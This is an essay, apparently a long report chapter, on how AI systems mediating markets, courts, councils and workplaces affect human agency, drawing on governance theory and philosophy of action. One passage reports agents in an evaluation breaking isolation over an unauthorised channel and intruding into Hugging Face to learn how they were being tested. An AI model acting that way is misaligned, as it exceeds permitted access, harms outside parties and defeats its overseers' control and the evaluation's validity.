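# Human agency when AI systems mediate how institutions coordinate

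## Institutions, coordination and the AI systems between people

Human agency is people's capacity, alone or together, to set goals and shape outcomes to fit them. People exercise much of it through institutions. Someone who wants a home, a wage or a new bus route usually has to go through a market, an employer or a council, because what she gets depends on what many other people do. Clerks, brokers, managers and judges used to do nearly all the work of connecting these people, such as sorting applications, drafting proposals, negotiating terms and applying rules to cases. AI systems now do some of this work, and how much say people keep over the outcome has become a question for economists, lawyers, political philosophers and the engineers who build the systems.

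### How institutions coordinate

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which many people coordinate, meaning that they fit their actions together. Markets, courts, firms and councils are the standard examples. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes institutions as organising participation, incentives, information and authority. A small-claims court does all of this. The law sets who may sue, fees discourage frivolous claims, rules of evidence determine what the judge hears, and the judge decides the case, subject to appeal.

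Törnberg uses the economist Douglass North's distinction between formal rules and informal norms. A housing office may have a regulation on late documents and a habit of phoning people before refusing them. The habit may matter more to claimants, but software that follows only the regulation leaves out the phone call. Törnberg also draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday dealings, collective-choice rules govern how people make and change operational rules, and constitutional rules settle who has the authority to make and change them. An AI system that works out a benefit payment operates at the operational level, while one that drafts proposals for a referendum operates at the collective-choice level, where a mistake reaches everyone the new rule covers.

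People coordinate mainly by price, command, rule, bargain or vote, and most institutions mix several of these. A poor harvest raises the price of tomatoes, and shoppers buy fewer without having heard about the harvest. A ward manager tells a nurse to work on Saturday. Drivers stop at a red light because each can count on the others to do the same. Two flatmates agree that one takes the larger room and pays more for it. Members of a tennis club vote to raise the fee, and those who voted against it pay it too.

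*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) draws on two classic explanations of why people coordinate in one way rather than another. Friedrich Hayek explained how prices coordinate knowledge scattered among many people. Ronald Coase argued that firms exist partly because using the price mechanism is costly. A hospital, for example, finds it cheaper to put a nurse on a roster than to hire someone separately for each shift. If Coase is right, a technology that changes these costs can change how people coordinate. Gondauri and Batiashvili expect AI systems to take over part of the searching, matching and contracting, and to bring new costs, such as those from model errors and gaps in the audit trail.

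### The degrees of AI mediation

In AI mediation, an AI system selects, translates, negotiates, decides or carries out what passes between people in an institution. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a poem is using AI without mediation. An employer who lets software rank job applicants puts a system between himself and the applicants, which introduces what the philosopher Seth Lazar calls intermediary power. Mediation comes in degrees, and hiring can illustrate all of them.

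At the lowest degree of mediation, the system filters what people see. For example, software ranks 300 applications and a manager reads the first 20. She still makes every choice, but from a set she did not assemble, and she can't notice the absence of a candidate she never saw. The other 280 applicants lose the chance to persuade a person.

A system that drafts goes further by writing up three candidates, each with a proposed salary, for the manager to choose from. Her work shifts from composing to approving. She can reject all three, but then she has to do the work herself, which a busy manager has good reason to avoid.

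When the system negotiates, it exchanges offers on pay and start date with the applicant or with software acting for the applicant. The manager sets limits beforehand and sees the result. She does not hear why the applicant wanted Fridays free, and she may never learn that a better arrangement for both of them was possible.

When an AI system decides whom to hire, people choose the criteria beforehand and may hear complaints afterwards, but nobody considers the particular case at the moment of decision. Someone can still review the decision before it takes effect, unless the system also carries it out by issuing the contract, opening the payroll record and sending the rejections. Anyone who objects after that must undo those steps, and the rejected applicants may have taken other jobs by then.

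This order ranks systems by how much of the work they do in place of people, which is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. A filter that every large employer in a city uses may affect an applicant's prospects far more than a system that settles one start date. A system's degree can also differ from its official description, as when a manager approves every draft unread and so in effect lets the system decide.

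### AI agents and their principals

Much mediation needs only a fixed program, which executes steps written in advance. A bank's standing order, for example, pays the rent on the first of each month. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, on behalf of a person or body called its principal. Most current agents consist of a language model connected to software such as a browser, a memory store or a payment service, and the model selects each step based on the result of the last one. An agent told to keep housing costs down might look up rents nearby, write to the landlord, propose a longer lease and return with an offer. The principal supplied the goal and perhaps some limits, but nobody wrote the steps in advance.

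Gondauri and Batiashvili draw much the same boundary. In their scheme, a digital system stores and transmits information, a platform governs how its users deal with each other, and an automated system takes over or supports particular tasks. A system becomes agentic when it takes part in selecting, ordering, executing and checking economic action. They add that a firm can use AI tools heavily without delegating anything important to them. High adoption figures therefore don't necessarily mean that firms have delegated much to AI.

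An agent can take steps far from anything its principal had in mind, as happened in a July 2026 incident that Törnberg recounts. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation and meant them to work in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it, and divided up tasks. Around 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how the evaluation worked. Because the evaluation tested hacking ability, the incident is weak evidence about what an agent negotiating rent would do. But a fixed program could not have done this unless someone had written the channel and the attack into it.

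A more ordinary problem is that context can get lost when agents pass work to one another. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that groups of agents divide labour and follow routines as human organisations do, but lack the trust, professional identity and sense of responsibility that hold human groups together. Agents are held together by prompts, memory, permissions and records instead. At each handoff, the next agent may know only what the previous agent's compressed summary included. In Liu's simulation of 8,000 synthetic tasks and in runs with real language models, arrangements that copied human teams often did worse than those in which agents shared a record. The experiments cover stylised office and software work, and Liu does not offer them as an estimate of how deployed systems behave. But they suggest one way a person's wishes could get lost without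 anyone intending it.

### How far mediation has gone by late 2026

Most coordination does not yet run through AI models. Gondauri and Batiashvili report that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks do not exist, so the evidence is indirect and comes from surveys of AI use and a few well-documented services.

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reprints the series, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025 and 25.0% for the two weeks ending on 1 November 2026. Use is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated an average of 40.7% for businesses with 250 or more employees over six surveys to early October. After an executive order, the Bureau now asks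 firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, but the total barely moved when the wording changed, from 24.6% to 24.2%. European figures are similar. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026, and the European Data Portal puts AI use among EU companies at 20.0% in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021.

These numbers can understate or overstate how much AI mediates between people. Workers use AI at firms that do not report it. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, compared with about 18% of firms. But a firm can also use AI without putting it between people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer Census questionnaire and found that adopting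 firms used AI mostly for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). They used it least for distribution, production and sourcing, where much of the coordination with other firms takes place. Two thirds of the adopters used AI only to support tasks. Only about one in ten businesses answered the questionnaire, though this still produced some 117,000 responses. Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national retailer. When firms are weighted by employment, the share using AI rises from 18% to 32%, according to the paper's abstract.

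Among small businesses, AI agents are rarer than chatbots. In August 2026 the bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses, and 86% of them used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of those users relied on stand-alone chatbots, while only 18% had adopted agentic AI. The alumni are not typical of small businesses, since the comparable figure for AI use in the Census series is a quarter, and agents are probably even rarer elsewhere.

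In procurement, though, software already negotiates with people. Walmart bargains with suppliers using a system from Pactum. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* (about 2023) relayed Pactum's statement that the technology had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously, saving 3% on average. Roughly 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. By July 2026, Procurement Magazine (2026) described Walmart as using Pactum's agents at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Pactum now claims more than 50 large customers and over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell. Most of these figures come from Pactum, which sells the system, so they should be treated with some caution.

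According to a June interview in Procurement Magazine (2026), major contracts still need human judgement, but buyers never negotiated with the vast majority of suppliers because they lacked the staff. If that is right, the software has mostly created negotiations where there were none, rather than replacing conversations between people, and the large buyer wrote the rules for them.

Arbitration, in which parties agree to have a neutral third person settle their dispute privately, is closer to a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party, documents-only construction disputes in which both sides opt in. Despite its name, the system filters and drafts, and a person decides. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the procedure. The system summarises the case, and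 the parties check the summary. A human arbitrator then reviews the summary and the parties' comments, and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. The system drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises if necessary and finalises.

Whether the person decides in substance or only in form depends on how closely they read the file. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had published no firm guidance on that. A Canadian decision, apparently the first of its kind, has set aside an arbitral award for over-reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the problem of detecting such reliance when the text contains no obvious blunder. American law is also unsettled. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the legal scholar Amy Schmitz doubts that courts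 would have to enforce an award that no human had signed off. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

Despite the attention it has received, the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an account of the service by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The association's estimate that it cuts costs by 35 to 45% was therefore based on tests, not decided disputes.

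Business surveys and private arbitration do not cover government, where computerised decisions about benefits and fraud began before language models and so have a longer record.

### The tenant's case

An invented case shows several degrees of mediation in one person's life. A tenant's lease is up for renewal, and her landlord wants 1,200 a month. She tells her AI agent, which comes with an app she subscribes to, that she would like to stay and can afford 1,100. The landlord's agent belongs to a company that manages several thousand flats. The two agents trade offers for less than a minute and settle on 1,090, with a two-year term and a clause that makes her pay for minor repairs. Her agent signs the lease because she had allowed it to accept any rent below her limit.

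A woman's local council uses a model to decide housing benefit. The model takes her income from payroll records, treats a month of overtime as regular pay and lowers her benefit by 70 a month. Her next payment is already smaller. She receives a letter stating the new amount and where to appeal.

Later that year the city holds a vote on zoning, the rules about what owners may build where. A city system has processed 4,000 comments from residents and drafted three options for her district. In her comment, she had asked for more family-sized flats. None of the options includes them, so she votes for the one she dislikes least. She cannot tell whether few other residents wanted them or the system dropped her request.

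Whether these arrangements leave people in charge depends on what being in charge means. The tenant got a rent she can afford, on terms she never discussed. She can appeal against the benefit decision, but only if she can work out what went wrong. Her vote counted in full, though neither she nor her neighbours wrote the options. Being in charge might mean that outcomes vary with what people want, that people can understand why a decision was made, that the goals are their own, or that they can reverse the decision. An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. The answer may also depend on whether such systems spread by making it easy for everybody to bargain, by moving decisions to a centre, or by letting institutions run without people.

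## What it means to be governed by algorithms

Algorithmic governance means that computational rules or models shape what people do and what opportunities they get. The council model that cut the tenant's housing benefit is one example. The term covers companies as well as governments, since ranking job applicants or online sellers also affects their opportunities, and it covers ordinary software as well as AI. Most of the theory is older than today's language models, and much of it began with the practical question of what happens to an office when a computer replaces the clerks.

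### From the office to the program

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as impersonal rule. An official holds a defined post in a hierarchy, follows written procedures and keeps records, so two people in the same circumstances should get the same decision whichever official they meet. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) recounts Weber's comparison of a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine. His ideal official carried out an order as if it matched his own convictions, and in return took little blame for decisions that followed the rules. But a person still had to apply each rule, and could misread it or quietly ignore it.

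The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that computer code regulates people, as law does. A law against copying films threatens to punish people who copy them, while a digital lock on the file prevents the copying. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) reports that Lessig called the second approach "coding problems away". Because people write all code, somebody has chosen what the lock allows.

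*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how code entered the Dutch office for student grants. The office began as a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials dealt with applicants directly and had wide freedom to decide for themselves. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They could also be unfair. Girls might get less than boys on the grounds that a girl could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

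The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less and less discretion. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the office began turning into a system-level bureaucracy. Applicants entered their own data, other agencies' computers supplied the rest, and the remaining staff mostly built systems, managed the process or dealt with questions and complaints.

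The discretion had moved to the people who designed the system. They had to define vague terms and turn legal rules into decision trees, and they could get this wrong. An administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student grant system. A designer's misreading affects every applicant, not just those handled by one clerk. In the tenant's case, someone decided how the model would treat a month of overtime, probably without thinking of anyone in her position.

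Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, and at first the notice did not give the agency's telephone number.

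Bovens and Zouridis see some benefits in this change. A computer cannot look out of the window to see whether a student came by car, and they cite research in similar agencies that found a strong improvement in the legal quality of decisions. They limit their claim to large offices that process thousands of cases under detailed rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. In a follow-up, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) also discuss organisations that use data science to plan where to intervene. Language models may widen the range of organisations affected, since they can process a claimant's letter that would not fit any decision tree.

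### Algocracy and the hypernudge

The word "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithm, comes from research on how firms organise work. In the working paper *Technologically Coded Authority: The Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, the sociologist Aneesh (2002) began with the shrinking of middle management and distinguished three ways of governing an organisation. Bureaucratic governance relies on official positions, panoptic governance on surveillance, and algocratic governance on code.

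Aneesh (2009), in *Global Labor*, applied the idea to people in India who worked online for American corporations. No bureaucracy directly controlled them across continents, and he found that software organised their work instead. A program for handling insurance claims, say, might not open the next screen until the worker has filled in every field on the current one, so no manager has to tell her to complete the form or check that she has. Aneesh therefore treated algocracy as a form of governance alongside bureaucracy, which runs on legal rules, and the market, which runs on prices.

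Aneesh uses "algocracy" to describe a way of organising work. The philosopher John Danaher applies the word to public decisions, as a warning about systems that limit people's participation in these decisions and their understanding of them. He considers these limits a threat to the decisions' legitimacy. In *Algorithmic governance* (2017), Danaher, Hogan and colleagues treat the word as a more provocative name for algorithmic governance in general. They think algorithmic governance differs from Weber's bureaucracy largely in degree, since offices have long collected data and divided up tasks, and computers do this faster and on a larger scale.

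Danaher and colleagues also report that such systems are commonly broken down into four stages: collecting data, processing it, using the result and learning from what happened. People may be in the loop, taking part in each decision; on the loop, supervising and able to step in; or off the loop altogether. The Dutch grant office moved its officials from in the loop to nearly off it in about thirty years.

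The legal scholar Karen Yeung analyses algorithmic regulation as a cycle of control in which the regulator sets a standard, monitors what people do and adjusts their behaviour towards the standard. In Dutch speed enforcement, the speed limit is the standard, cameras monitor drivers and fines adjust their behaviour. A system can also adjust behaviour without a penalty, and Yeung calls one way of doing this the hypernudge. An ordinary nudge arranges choices so that people tend towards one of them, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. A hypernudge keeps rearranging the choices for each person in response to what she has done before. For example, if a customer has hesitated over delivery costs in the past, a shopping site can offer her free delivery just as she is about to leave.

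Lazar thinks a hypernudge may be further from an ordinary nudge than Yeung allows. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced nudging, meant it to influence people for their own good without manipulating them. But a hypernudge can be plainly manipulative and serve only the seller.

### Power from the inside

Lazar asks what kind of power these systems give, and to whom. His "Algorithmic City" is the network of social relations that algorithms mediate. It extends beyond social media, online marketplaces and email filters to software that monitors warehouse workers and BlackRock's Aladdin, a platform for managing investments. The City excludes many influential uses of AI. For example, a model that estimates risk for a judge deciding on bail falls outside it, because the model provides analysis but doesn't carry communication between the judge and the defendant.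 Lazar's City is therefore narrower than algorithmic governance, which includes any computation that shapes people's chances.

Lazar distinguishes extrinsic from intermediary power within the City. Extrinsic power limits relations between people from outside, while intermediary power makes up the relations themselves. A law against threatening messages is extrinsic, because people can still send such messages, though the state may punish them afterwards. A messaging service has intermediary power over its users, because it determines whether a message arrives and what kinds of reply are possible.

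Intermediary power is much older than computers. Brokers and matchmakers have it, and so does Iago in *Othello*, who ruins a marriage by controlling what husband and wife believe about each other. Such people can adapt to whoever they deal with, but they handle only a few relations at a time. Languages and legal categories shape the relations of millions, but nobody can alter them at will. Lazar's central claim is that algorithmic intermediaries combine this reach with the broker's ability to adapt. When Mark Zuckerberg decided to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts, Facebook could change its News Feed for everyone who used it. One advantage is that responsibility is easier to assign than it is for the grammar of a language, because a company chose how its feed works.

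A platform's owner has power over its users and can ruin a small business by moving it down the search results. The platform also affects how much power users have over one another, for example by making it easy or hard for a crowd to harass one person. Over time, these effects change wider social structures, as dating apps have changed how people meet.

Intermediary power makes it easier to govern by pre-emption. Pre-emption removes an option or steers people away from it in advance, whereas coercion leaves people able to break a rule and punishes them if they do. After users groped other people's avatars in Meta's virtual world Horizon, Meta put a boundary around each avatar that others cannot cross, rather than banning groping and punishing offenders. Lazar also counts hypernudges and decisions about which new options to create as pre-emptive.

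Lazar takes the idea to its limit with an imaginary city called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives in a virtual world. Nobody can steal or commit assault there, because the system won't carry out the attempt. The city needs no police and has no laws that anyone could disobey. Its designers still decide what everyone can do, so a theory that covers only when a state may coerce people would leave out their power. Lazar doubts that anyone could build such a place, given old code and security flaws. He uses the example to separate governing from coercing, and defines governing as settling, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that make up an institution or community.

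By that definition, Lazar thinks language models already govern their users to some extent. He describes a training method in which one copy of a model writes two answers to a request and another copy ranks them against a list of written principles. Further training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that ranked higher. The principles in the first such list for Anthropic's model Claude overlapped and conflicted, and none had priority over the others. The model therefore did much of the interpreting, and its developers could not foresee every result. He concludes that both the company and the model exercise power over users, although he does not hold the model morally responsible.

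### Does the law do the same?

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen, who commented on an earlier version of Lazar's lecture, agrees in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023) that designing a platform is a form of governing. But she thinks Lazar exaggerates the contrast with law. Pre-emption can come from outside a relation, as when armrests on park benches stop people from lying down to sleep. Legal systems also pre-empt. Well into the 1880s, married women in the United States could not own property in their own names. No law had to forbid it, because a wife counted legally as an extension of her husband. American women were not eligible for credit in their own names until 1974.

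Jørgensen instead proposes that the kind of option determines how much control is possible, and that it matters little whether the controller uses law or code. Some options, such as getting married, running for office or scoring a touchdown, exist only because a social practice defines them. Whoever controls the practice can withhold the option completely, online or offline. Other options, such as speaking or selling things, are general-purpose, and it is difficult to block some uses while allowing the rest. For example, protesters in China in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a censor to object to. Online, their supporters got past the filters with long posts that repeated words such as "good" and "correct".

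This is a good argument against treating pre-emption as unique to algorithms. It is a weaker objection to Lazar's point about adaptation, because a platform can quickly and easily change what a single user sees, while a bench is the same for everyone who sits on it and even a sudden change in the law usually applies to a whole category of people. Jørgensen also notes that automated rules depend less on the cooperation of street-level officials, so there are fewer chances for someone to decide not to enforce them, as a police officer did when letting the Dutch drivers off with a warning.

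### Four borderline cases

A doubtful case counts as algorithmic governance if it meets Lazar's definition of governing and computation helps to apply the norms. When a council decides that cars should go slowly on a street, a speed bump enforces that norm without a police officer. This is governance, but it isn't algorithmic because it involves no computation. The Dutch cameras use computers to enforce a similar norm, so they count as algorithmic governance even though they rely on traditional punishment.

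Whether a credit score governs people depends partly on how lenders use it. If a loan officer reads the score alongside an applicant's payslips and then decides for herself, the score is only evidence. If the bank automatically rejects everyone below 600, it has turned the score into a rule. Even without a cutoff, a score can govern people when most lenders rely on it, because borrowers start arranging their finances to raise it. The company that calculates the score is then in effect setting a standard of good financial behaviour, even if it sees itself as only supplying information.

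A ranked feed counts as a way of governing people by algorithm, although it has no rule for a reader to break. The company decides what to reward, and the system applies that decision each time it orders the posts. Writers who want an audience adapt to it. A newspaper editor also has intermediary power when she decides what goes on the front page, but she cannot rearrange the page for each reader. A feed that shows the newest posts first is a weaker case. Someone chose that rule too, but it does not adapt to what readers do.

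A model that negotiates is the hardest case. The tenant's agent bargained for her over one flat, within a limit she had set, and the landlord could have refused. It exercised power on her behalf but set no norms for anyone else. By contrast, if the landlord's agent insists on the same repair clause in several thousand flats, and tenants have few other places to go, the company is setting the terms of renting for much of the town. Walmart's suppliers are in a similar position when they bargain with software under rules Walmart wrote. Whether a negotiating program governs therefore depends on how many people its terms bind and whether they can go elsewhere.

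### Tool, actor or structure

These cases leave open what an AI system is inside an institution. The everyday answer is that it is a tool. The best argument for this is that an official who uses a model should remain responsible for the result, just as she would if she added up an income with a calculator. She does not need to know how the model works, provided she can check its output. For example, if a model highlights where two documents disagree, she can read both to see whether it is right. Schmitz and Bryson do not think "tool" is an adequate description, but they accept that people can check outputs in this way. They also note that governments have so far used AI mostly for specific purposes, much as they would use a tool.

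One objection to calling AI a tool draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom a tool has a definite purpose and gets its meaning from the person who applies it to a problem. That description fits a calculator better than a general-purpose model from a global supplier, especially one that can use other software or hire services without human approval. People also tend to trust computer output too readily, which researchers call automation bias. An official who approves 200 model decisions a day may have no real chance to check them. Calling the model her tool then makes her what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she could not control.

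*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system counts as an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily avoid it. The paper does not claim that these systems are conscious or that they are persons. When a fraud detection system flags a customer and the bank freezes her account, both she and the bank are responding to the flag as if it were a decision. A market does not qualify as an actor because it has no clear boundary and issues no decisions of its own.

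Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' best argument compares AI with companies. A company has no mind either, but people found it practical to negotiate with companies and sue them, and the law came to treat them as actors. They argue that regulators who see AI only as a product will look for defects in particular uses and miss the power that builds up when many institutions depend on the same system.

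The test may be too easy to pass, though. A traffic light would pass, because drivers organise their behaviour around it, treat red as a command and cannot easily bypass it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would probably exclude the light because they also list qualities of AI actors, including opacity and the ability to combine information from vast numbers of people. But opacity shows only that people do not understand a system, which is a poor reason to call it an actor. The comparison with companies also has a weak point, because a fine works on a company when its owners lose money and its managers fear for their jobs, whereas a model has nothing comparable to lose.

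Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede part of this. They say that AI gets all its legitimacy from the people and institutions that rely on it, and that a system cannot apologise or promise to reform. One of their examples is the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled their exams. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. The algorithm affected people's lives, but the public directed its anger at the government, which had the power to withdraw the grades and did so, using teachers' assessments instead.

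Schmitz and Bryson take a position between these two, arguing that an AI system is part of an institution's structure, like its hierarchy, procedures and files. A procedure changes what officials can do and how they share responsibility, but nobody holds the procedure itself responsible. Similarly, an official may cite a model's output to justify a decision, as she might cite a precedent, but people remain responsible for both. To keep it that way, the institution needs clear lines of human accountability, staff who can verify the outputs, and a willingness to forgo AI where it would damage the institution's legitimacy or long-term stability. Otherwise it creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, where responsibility disappears because people wrongly attribute it to the machine.

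The political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors argue more broadly that large models are social technologies that continue the work of markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and an official category condenses a complicated life into an entry on a form. Large models similarly condense a huge amount of human writing into something other people can use. This explains why the old complaints that bureaucracy is opaque and treats people as cases fit AI so well. It also suggests that societies can draw on their long experience of controlling such systems.

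One difficulty for both views is that an AI agent, unlike prices or a filing system, takes steps of its own, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. This does not make the agent responsible, but it makes the agent harder to supervise than a written procedure. A government may also depend on an outside supplier that can change the model or go out of business, a risk it rarely faces with a filing system.

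Schmitz and Bryson also argue, following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, that public administration is stable partly because officials differ in their moral outlook. Some are strict, others are lenient, and some may refuse an improper order or report it. If a single model takes over much of their work, government loses that variety and some of the resistance an extreme government would meet. Good lines of accountability would not restore it, so Schmitz and Bryson want institutions to keep enough staff and give them enough freedom to disagree.

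The tenant's complaint about her benefit depends on which description she accepts. If the model is a tool, she should complain about the official who used it, if there was one. If it is an actor, she might want a regulator with power over the model itself. If it is part of the council's structure, the council is responsible for the error, including whoever decided to count a month of overtime as regular pay. The structural description fits her case best because it leads her to people who can correct the rule for other claimants too.

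## What human agency is, and how it can be lost

Suppose the council admits that it should not have counted the tenant's overtime as regular pay, and refunds her. She still had no part in deciding how the model treats overtime, and the council could change the rule again next year without telling her. Whether she is still missing something important depends on what human agency is.

The word "agency" covers more than the capacity to set ends and shape outcomes according to them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes it as seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all of this without outside control. By that measure, a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency, and the software that negotiated the tenant's lease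 has more. Philosophers of action have mostly asked the narrower question of what makes an action a person's own rather than something that merely happens to her.

### Reasons, motives and plans

Most later work on agency builds on the account given by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, both held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, and that a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. For example, someone might turn on the light because she wants to read and believes the light will help. If this also alerts a burglar outside, the same action is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar".

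Davidson added that the reason must cause the action in the right way. In one of his examples, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought of letting go so unnerves him that his hands loosen, and the man falls. The climber's desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. So a person's desire can cause the outcome she wants without her bringing it about as an agent.

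For Anscombe, people who act intentionally can say what they are doing and why without watching themselves to find out. *Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, applies this to a man who draws a robot and lets an AI tool do part of the arm. If a friend asks why he shaded that part the way he did, he can only answer that the tool did it. The paper uses Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas's distinction between systems that are too complex to follow and systems whose workings are visible but match no reason that people find meaningful. Publishing the code would not help with the second kind.

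People often act without knowing the full reason. A sailor hauls on a rope because the captain ordered it, and only the captain knows the plan. Zhang and Varshney accept this as real agency because the sailor can defer to somebody who knows the reason. They argue that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, since it is not conscious and cannot take part in giving and questioning reasons. Their argument doesn't need such a strong claim. A captain who relies on a printed tide table still knows why he is sailing at six. The sailor's position gets worse when a decision has passed through so many systems that nobody on board could explain it, whether or not any of them is conscious.

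A person can act for a reason without the action being fully their own. In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may take a drug because he wants it, while wishing he didn't. He acts for a reason, but he does not identify with the desire that moves him. Frankfurt thought that this ability to reflect on one's motives and endorse or reject them distinguishes persons from other agents. Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and asked why it should have special authority. His objection is especially relevant to technology that shapes preferences. A fitness app could make a user want to exercise every day and also want to be the kind of person who does, and her endorsement would then show little about whether the idea was hers.

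Michael Bratman looked for that authority in how people organise their lives over time. He argued that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief, because it settles a question and lets a person build further plans on the answer. Someone who has decided to move in spring stops looking for a local piano teacher. People also have policies about their own motives, such as never acting on anger when they answer a letter. Bratman thinks such policies can represent where a person stands because they keep her life coherent over the years, although she can always revise them.

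### Acting through other people

These accounts mostly describe one person acting for herself. The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished three forms of agency. In personal agency people act directly, in proxy agency they have someone else act for them, and in collective agency they act as a group. A tenant can haggle with her landlord, hire a lawyer to do it or join a tenants' union. Bandura thought it reasonable to use proxies, since nobody has the time or skill to do everything. But he noted that people also hand over things they could do well enough themselves, to escape the effort and responsibility. They then lose practice, and their security comes to depend on the proxy's competence and favour.

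The economist Amartya Sen separated agency from well-being. People have aims besides their own welfare, and agency freedom is the freedom to pursue whatever aims they think they should pursue. A nurse who wants to work in an epidemic abroad gains agency freedom when the border opens, though she may end up ill and exhausted. More agency can therefore make a person worse off, and she may still have good reason to want it. Sen also distinguished the power to get the results one would choose from control over the steps that lead to them.

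According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their affairs. Domination means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. The encyclopedia's article on domination describes it as an imbalance of power, with master and slave as the most obvious case.

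"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, and writers in Pettit's tradition disagree about what kind of control is enough. Some think it is enough for effective rules, known to everyone, to reliably limit the power. Pettit and others think the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only with at least 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions.

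Some critics say that non-domination is just an obscure name for being reasonably sure that nobody will interfere. Pettit replies that a person with an exceptionally kind master can be sure of that too, but is still subject to the master's power. He would rather reduce that power than improve the master's character. AI developers face the same choice between making a system benevolent and making sure that people can overrule it. But non-domination can't be the only thing that matters, because a community could control every detail of its members' lives through fair and well-known rules and leave them almost nothing to decide for themselves.

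### Four tests of agency

Agency is different from welfare, choice, control and power, though it is easily confused with them. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, and it can improve through luck alone, such as an inheritance. Choice means selecting among options, which the tenant could do in the zoning vote even though she wanted none of them. Control means being able to determine what happens, and a thermostat can control a room's temperature without having goals of its own. Power is the ability to produce effects, including on other people. The landlord's company has power over thousands of tenants, far more than it needs to run its own affairs. A retired person may have plenty of agency in her own life without having power over anyone.

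The accounts suggest four tests for any arrangement in which people and AI systems reach a decision. They are a working summary, and none of these writers proposed them as a set.

An arrangement passes the test of influence if outcomes vary with what people want. One way to check is to ask whether the result would have changed to match if they had wanted something else. The test draws on Sen's idea of effective power and on Bandura's view that people can exert influence personally, through a proxy or as a group. A single vote almost never changes an election, but the voters together have influence if different votes would have produced a different government.

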